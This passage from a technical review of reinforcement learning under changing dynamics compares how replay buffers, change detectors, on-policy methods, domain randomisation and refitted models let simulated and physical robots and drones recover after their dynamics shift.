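In simulation, Iten and colleagues gradually weakened the motors of a pendulum, a half-cheetah and a hopper. One agent emptied its data buffer at intervals, another kept only the most recent episodes, and a third kept everything. The three did about equally well while the dynamics were constant. Once the motors began to weaken, the agent that kept everything fell much further behind the best possible policy than the other two. For the half-cheetah and hopper, the agents that discarded data also occasionally mixed fresh random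 values into their networks, so the smaller buffer may not explain all of their advantage.

All the agents in these 2026 experiments improve their policies with predicted rollouts, and none uses an observed-outcome update. Such an update would tolerate halved motor strength in a single reach, but it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain in walking, which requires hundreds of actions.

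### Detecting a change

An agent that discards data only when necessary has to notice the change first. The prediction error of its own model is an obvious signal, but it also varies while the agent is still learning. Yang deals with this by comparing each new error with the recent average. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds that average. The detector keeps a running total,

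S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

and reports a change when S passes 8. Small random fluctuations cancel out or return the total to zero. If the error jumps to 3 standard deviations above average and stays there, S grows by 2.5 at each reading and passes 8 at the fourth. Yang's agent took one reading every 100 frames, so this would take about 400 frames.

In three runs, the detector responded 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled and raised no false alarms before then. The agent then recovered as well as when Yang triggered the response at the exact moment of the change. The delay is small compared with the tens of thousands of frames that recovery takes. These runs tested only a large, sudden change in an agent that had finished learning the task.

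Slow wear is harder to detect this way because the error is compared with its recent average, so a gradual enough rise looks like normal learning. A buffer that always drops its oldest data needs no detector and suits this case better, though it also drops useful data when nothing has changed. *Characterizing Replay Retention* uses the actuators' responses to estimate how large a change was and how outdated the stored data have become, and decides from both estimates whether to discard data.

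Methods based on prediction error cannot detect a change that leaves the agent's current experience the same. For example, Dyna-Q's model made no errors on the long path after the shortcut opened. To find such changes, an agent needs something like the exploration bonus of Dyna-Q+, and has to accept losing some reward while it explores.

### Model-free learners after a change

Yang and Iten and colleagues compared model-based agents with one another, so their results don't show whether a model-free learner would have recovered sooner. Old data can hold back model-free learners too, as the single-reach example showed for DDPG's critic.

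In longer tasks, outdated data can stay in the buffer for a long time. The DDPG agent in *Planning for Change* (2026) has a buffer of one million transitions. If a buffer that size is full when the system changes, half of its contents are still out of date 500,000 steps later. A robot that acts 20 times a second would take about seven hours to reach that point, although its policy might begin to recover sooner.

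DDPG's successors can still reach high returns under repeated changes. *RE-SAC* (2026) tested eight such replay-based learners on four simulated robots, redrawing the strength of gravity every 20,000 steps from between a thousandth and a thousand times its normal value. On the four-legged ant, SAC finished with an average return of about 3,900, but only about 1,100 in the worst quarter of cases. TD3, which adds a second critic to DDPG to prevent overestimates, had a return of 274 in the worst quarter. Two methods with especially pessimistic critics did far worse, and one of them, TQC, had returns near zero or negative on all four robots.

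These figures are final returns and don't measure how quickly the agents recovered after each change. The 400 changes used only 40 gravity levels, so each level occurred about ten times on average, and old data could become useful again. Some levels were so extreme that low returns may reflect the robot's physical limits more than poor adaptation.

**On-policy methods.** REINFORCE avoids stale data by learning only from trials of its current policy, as does PPO, a widely used descendant that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) compared PPO with replay-based learners on six tasks in which the dynamics or the rewards changed. PPO had the highest average return on three of them. But it never learned one of the others, which involved choosing between two boxes, and its return on an inverted pendulum dropped sharply late in training.

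Fresh data do not protect an agent from a policy that has stopped exploring. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, with probability p for A, and sets p through a parameter θ as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the expected reward is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

After long training in which action A was better, the probability p of choosing A may be 0.999. If B then becomes better, the policy gradient has the right sign but is 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5, because the agent hardly ever tries B. With a small, fixed learning rate, returning to p = 0.5 takes about 76 times as long from 0.999 as from 0.9. The model-free agent has no dynamics model to become outdated, but it recovers slowly because its policy still strongly favors A.

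Keeping a minimum amount of randomness in the policy prevents this slowdown but reduces reward somewhat while the environment stays the same. The REINFORCE agent of Garibbo and colleagues could not lose its exploration because the spread of its actions was fixed. Lost exploration might also explain PPO's late drop on the pendulum, but so might networks becoming less able to learn after long training.

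When masses changed continuously in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), PPO also earned less reward than an agent based on successor features, despite using more samples. Successor features predict which situations will follow an action separately from how much reward those situations bring, so they lie between a critic and a forward model. The successor-feature agent also had a mechanism for retaining what it learned over several timescales, so its advantage can't be attributed to successor features alone.

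*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RestartQ-UCB, a model-free method that restarts its learning to discard outdated estimates, much as a model-based method can by emptying its buffer. It also adds an optimism term that favours uncertain actions, which restores exploration as the bonus does in Dyna-Q+.

An agent can also keep its learned policy unchanged and correct for the change separately. In an example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), SAC learns to walk, and an adaptive controller then compensates for changes in the dynamics while the robot is moving. The walking policy doesn't need retraining, and the controller's task is much simpler than learning to walk from scratch. The tutorial uses the example to illustrate how to combine the two methods, not to prove that the combination works better than continuing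 to train SAC.

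## Trials on physical robots

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew how the model was wrong because they had introduced the error or changed the simulator themselves. On a physical robot, drag, friction and motor delays all differ from the model at once, by unknown amounts. Researchers can still measure whether the robot improves and how much real experience it needs.

### Correcting a wrong model with real trials

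Abbeel, Quigley and Ng tested their 2006 algorithm, which corrects the model's predictions with the errors from each real trial, in a flight simulator and then on a radio-controlled car. In the simulator, they made each of the flight model's 43 parameters wrong by up to 20%. Control based only on the wrong model gave a utility (total reward) of −13,028. The algorithm raised utility to −3,000 within five iterations.

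This result leaves out the hardest cases, since Abbeel and colleagues discarded the roughly one-fifth of wrong models that produced an unstable first controller. An algorithm that learns from real trials needs a first controller that can complete a trial.

On the car, utility improved by 97% on a turn, 88% on circles and 63% on a figure-8. Repeated runs ended as much as 50 cm apart, so corrections based on one run partly reflected chance. Both tests used pure model-based control as the baseline, so they don't show how a model-free learner would have done.

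The "signed derivative" method in Kolter's *Learning and Control with Inaccurate Models* (2010) needs only the signs of certain sensitivities from the model. In the one-number reach, where the theory identified the sign as the essential piece of knowledge, this would mean replacing ŵ with +1 or −1 and relying on the step size for the magnitude. With this method, a radio-controlled car learned to follow a set path after about 20 seconds of driving, and a small four-legged robot called LittleDog learned to jump up large steps.

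Kolter also combined recorded manoeuvres with an inaccurate model to make a full-sized car slide sideways into a parking space. The combination worked better than replaying the recorded commands or relying on the model alone.

### A simple physics model and a stabilising controller

Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*, took their derivatives from a few lines of textbook physics. In each iteration, the agent

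- runs its current policy on the robot and records the states and commands;
- evaluates the physics model's derivatives at the recorded states and carries them backwards in time from the rewards;
- averages the resulting gradients over the recorded runs and changes the policy.

This is an observed-outcome update. Errors in the derivatives multiply in long tasks, so Westenbroek and colleagues also used the physics model to design a low-level controller that steers the robot back towards a reference path. The policy, a neural network, adjusts this path and how strongly the controller steers.

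A version of their one-variable example shows why this helps. Suppose the real state follows x′ = 1.2x + u, while the model has 1.3 in place of 1.2. If the agent sets the commands directly, raising each one by one unit raises the state after 20 steps by 187 in reality and by 630 in the model. If a controller instead chooses u = 0.8(x̄ − x), where x̄ is the reference, raising the reference by one unit raises the state by 1.33 in reality and 1.6 in the model. With the controller, the model overestimates the sensitivity by 20% instead of by a factor of more than three.

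Westenbroek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their bound on the gradient's error grows exponentially with the length of the task if the robot amplifies small disturbances, but only as a power of the length if feedback damps them. The feedback controller must stabilise both the real robot and the model it was designed for, and it may be unclear how to build such a controller for tasks like handling objects.

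The team tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, both following a figure-8. The car's model ignored drag, motor delays and a tendency to pull to one side. The Go1 has 18 degrees of freedom, but its model included only its position and heading. The car improved clearly after eight iterations totaling 2.2 minutes of real driving, and the Go1 after seven iterations totaling 5.9 minutes.

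The trials on both robots compared the trained behaviour only with the behaviour before training. In a simulator of the car, the method learned faster than MBPO, the original SVG, SAC and PPO. All five methods used the same low-level controller, but only this one started with knowledge of the car's physics. SVG also computes its gradients along real trajectories, so the advantage over it probably comes from the physics model rather than from the use of observed outcomes. None of the other methods used the physics model to predict outcomes, so the comparison did not test whether using observed outcomes instead gives an advantage.

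A simulated double pendulum gives better evidence for the low-level controller itself. The model's masses were 70% of the true values and its arm lengths 90%. The policy performed better with the controller than without it, when errors in the gradient limited how good the policy could become.

### Running one model forwards and another backwards

An agent can also learn from states observed in a detailed simulator and derivatives taken from a simpler model. *Learning Quadrotor Control From Visual Features Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) does this for a four-rotor drone, using a much simpler model for the gradient because differentiating the full simulator is slow. The simulator includes air drag, motor speeds and transmission delays, and updates 1,000 times a second.

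Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, present DMO, a method that takes derivatives from a learned model. It doesn't need the simulator's own derivatives, which many simulators don't provide. They also ran the comparison missing from the car and quadruped study. One version of DMO evaluated the learned model's derivatives along the simulator's trajectories, and the other along trajectories that the learned model predicted. The first reached nearly twice the final performance of the second, averaged over the benchmark tasks with five runs each. Its gradients were also closer in direction to the simulator's exact ones.

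This is one of the most direct comparisons of observed and predicted outcomes among the experiments on long tasks. However, the model was wrong only because it was still being trained, and the simulator never changed.

With policies produced by DMO, a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, walked normally and balanced on its front legs. Amigo and colleagues trained the policies entirely in simulation and did not update them with data from the real robot. The trial shows that the policies transferred, but it included no planned disturbance, so it could not measure recovery time.

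### Why plain REINFORCE stays in the simulator

REINFORCE would avoid model error if it ran on the robot, but it needs too many trials. In the comparison by Amigo and colleagues, PPO, a more efficient successor, trained on up to 160 million simulated steps. A robot acting 50 times a second would need 37 days of continuous movement to collect that many. During this time, its motors would wear and its dynamics would drift from those the agent started with.

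Exploration is also dangerous, because random variation in the commands can make a walking robot fall. Each fall may break something, and somebody has to put the robot back at the start. REINFORCE also can't reuse trials from earlier policies.

Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, therefore kept this kind of learning in simulation. Three robot arms acted as fingers and pushed a cylinder towards a moving target. The learning method was the natural policy gradient, which rescales REINFORCE's gradient estimate to limit how much each update changes the policy's behaviour. Training took under three minutes on four computers, and the policy then worked on the real arms without further training.

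Learning in a simulator reintroduces model error. Lowrey and colleagues tested its effect by changing the mass of the simulated cylinder. The real cylinder weighed 0.34 kg. They trained one policy with the correct mass, one with 0.4 kg, and one with a mass drawn at random around 0.4 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. The correct mass gave the best policy, but the varied mass also gave a robust one, even though the average mass was wrong. The true mass was two standard deviations below that average, so training included some cylinders about as light as the real one.

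### Training across randomised simulators

In domain randomisation, the computer draws new values for properties such as mass and friction before each simulated rollout, and the agent learns a policy that earns a high reward on average over the draws. The agent can't exploit an error that occurs under only one set of values, since the same behaviour would fail under the others.

A policy trained for a range of robots fits no particular robot exactly. Suppose a command a moves an arm to y = wa, the target is at 1, and w varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. The single command with the smallest average squared miss is the mean of w divided by the mean of w², or 0.92. If w varies between 0.1 and 1.9, the best command falls to 0.79. The wider training range therefore makes the arm reach less far, and on an average arm, with w = 1, the miss grows from 0.08 to 0.21.

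A policy with memory can do better, because it can infer from its recent movements which kind of robot it is controlling. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), for example, compresses recent sensor readings into a short description of the current conditions, which the policy uses to choose its actions. The policy's parameters stay fixed on the robot, so it adapts without further gradient updates. RMA still depends on the simulators having covered conditions similar to the real ones.

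### Recovering from added weight, wind and oil

When conditions fall outside the training range, the agent has to learn again. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) do this while a drone is in the air in *Learning on the Fly*. They start with a simple physics model and train a small set of neural networks to predict the difference between the acceleration it predicts and the measured one. They retrain the networks every 3 seconds, and the agent improves its policy in the corrected simulation every 5 seconds. Gradients pass only through the simple model. Including the networks in the gradient took about 30% longer and brought no clear benefit.

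The correction has the same purpose as Abbeel and colleagues' correction, but it's a learned function of the state and command instead of a fixed list for one trajectory. The error in each update still comes from a simulated flight, so by the definitions used here this is a predicted-outcome method with a frequently refreshed model. The method keeps only the last 2 seconds of data when hovering and 5 seconds when following a path, so old data can't delay recovery for long.

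In the real test, Pan and colleagues attached a stand to a small drone, which raised its mass from 190 to 260 grams, and pointed a fan at it. The drone recovered its hovering position within two or three updates, or about 10 to 15 seconds. The paper's headline figure of 5 seconds is the computing time for training the policy, not the flight time.

The added mass may also have changed the sensitivity. If the flight controller was still set for the old mass, each thrust command would have produced about 73% of the expected acceleration. The simple model's sensitivity would then have been too large but would have had the right sign, so small gradient steps could still work.

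Pan and colleagues compared their method with others in a simulator. One of these, DATT, combines a PPO policy trained across randomised disturbances with an estimate of the current disturbance. Under a constant push within DATT's training range, both methods had hovering errors of about 1 cm. When the push was twice as strong as any in DATT's training, DATT's average error was 23 cm, compared with 10.5 cm for Pan and colleagues' method. DATT also crashed when following a path under the stronger push, but it was more accurate on one of the two paths when the push was within its training range. Relearning therefore helped most in conditions that the randomised training had not covered.

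In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested larger changes on a 19 kg two-legged robot with small, pointed feet, which either carried a 15 kg load or walked on an oiled plastic sheet. For each condition, they recorded about 30 minutes of walking with 20 different policies, refitted a learned forward model to the data, and ran PPO entirely inside that model to produce a new policy. The original policy had failed every trial, while the new one succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil.

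PPO is a model-free algorithm, but here it learned from predicted outcomes, so errors in the model could mislead it. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by lowering the reward wherever the predictions in an ensemble disagreed. In simulation, this penalty raised the success rate on slippery ground from 78% to 94%. The training data also mattered. A model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell over immediately. Collecting the same amount of data with 320 policies instead of one raised the final policy's normalised return from 0.15 to 0.90.

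Shorter simulated rollouts also helped. On slippery ground, policies trained on 2-second rollouts succeeded in 94% of simulated trials, compared with 13% for policies trained on 20-second rollouts.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives, again only in simulation.

| Method | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation, which excludes both conditions | 3% | 54% |
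| Wide randomisation, which includes both | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with wide randomisation | 70% | 95% |
| Ordinary simulator with refitted mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Refitted learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy with wide randomisation stayed stable by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. This is a more extreme case of the overcautious reaching in the earlier example. Refitting the ordinary simulator worked for the load but not for the slippery floor, where it estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25. A physics model with only two adjustable numbers can fit the data with the wrong values, and the policy then trains on a simulated floor with the wrong friction.

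*QuadVerse* (2026) tested a four-legged robot under a less drastic disturbance, the ordinary gap between the simulator and the real robot. The policy continued training with a fixed, learned correction to the simulator's dynamics. On the real robot, the resulting policy followed paths more accurately than the original on five tasks with ten trials each, especially when turning.

### Model-free fine-tuning on the robot

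Model-free learning on hardware is practical when training in simulation has already produced a nearly adequate policy. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) used PPO to fine-tune a jumping policy on a real Go2. They froze the original network and learned only a small correction to each layer, which cut the number of trainable parameters by about 99%. A separate recovery policy took over if the robot tilted too far.

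In 60 minutes, the reward rose from −19 to −7. It levelled off near −15 when the whole network was fine-tuned with the same recovery policy. Both versions were model-free, so the result shows that restricting the update helps, but not how a model-based learner would have done. Daneshmand and colleagues also describe PPO's inability to reuse earlier data as a significant bottleneck.

The restriction also reduced falls and crashes. During jump training, full fine-tuning averaged 69 failures per run without the recovery policy and 17.5 with it, while the small correction averaged 2. Daneshmand and colleagues don't make clear whether these counts come from the robot or a simulator.

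When they adapted the policy but not the critic, learning failed to reach a good gait, and the critic's final error was about 30 times larger than when they adapted both. PPO commonly uses its critic to estimate later rewards as well as to provide a baseline, so an outdated critic can bias the update. In plain REINFORCE, an outdated baseline only adds noise.

*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports the same problem with learners that use a replay buffer, as DDPG does, based on more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a Go1 and a small race car. Fine-tuning often fails because the policy follows a critic that hasn't yet adapted to the robot. The remedy is to train the critic first and then change the policy slowly, while keeping earlier data in the buffer.

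Whether old data remains useful may depend on how much the dynamics change. The simulated walker recovered from doubled gravity only after discarding its old experience, but old data remained useful when gravity rose by only half. A good simulator resembles the robot closely enough for most of its data to remain useful too.

### What field trials cannot isolate

The hardware trials that report how much real experience learning took differ in almost every other respect.

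| Study | Robot and disturbance | Real experience | Comparison on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter | Small car, ordinary model error | About 20 seconds | Initial controller |
| Westenbroek and colleagues | Small car, ordinary model error | 2.2 minutes | Before training |
| Westenbroek and colleagues | Go1, ordinary model error | 5.9 minutes | Before training |
| Pan and colleagues | Drone, 37% more mass and wind | 10 to 15 seconds | Before adaptation |
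| Dai and colleagues | Two-legged robot, 15 kg load or oil | About 30 minutes each | Before adaptation |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Go2, ordinary simulator error | 60 minutes | Full fine-tuning |

The methods can't be ranked by these times, because hovering is easier to relearn than jumping and each robot started with a different policy. Comparing the results with the untrained policy shows that learning helped, but not which part of the method helped. In the simulated tests, the low-level controller, the simulator training and the choice of data all changed the results, and any of them could matter as much as where the agent evaluates the error.

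The small number of trials adds to the uncertainty. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to over 99%, and five in five with any rate above about 48%. The improvement from zero is still convincing, but these trials don't show whether the robot copes better with oil than with a heavy load.

The review *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) discusses a four-legged robot whose policy transferred from a differentiable simulator to the physical robot without further training. It points out that this success doesn't prove that the simulator's gradients were unbiased, or that the policy hadn't exploited the simulator's errors elsewhere.

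Checking a gradient directly requires returning to the same state and trying slightly different actions, which is easy only in a simulator. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) did this from 5,456 states of a simulated humanoid. It shifted 64 consecutive actions in the direction of a learned model's gradient and measured how much of the predicted improvement appeared. The typical share was about 95% when the gradient was smaller than the median, 45% when it was three to ten times the median, and 8% or less when it was larger still. The least reliable gradients were therefore the ones that would move the policy furthest. A walking robot could have the same problem without it showing in the average reward.

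None of these hardware trials ran all three kinds of update (predicted-outcome, observed-outcome and model-free) on the same robot after the same change. None of them damaged a robot or reversed one of its controls either, so they did not test the sign error that should make an observed-outcome update fail.
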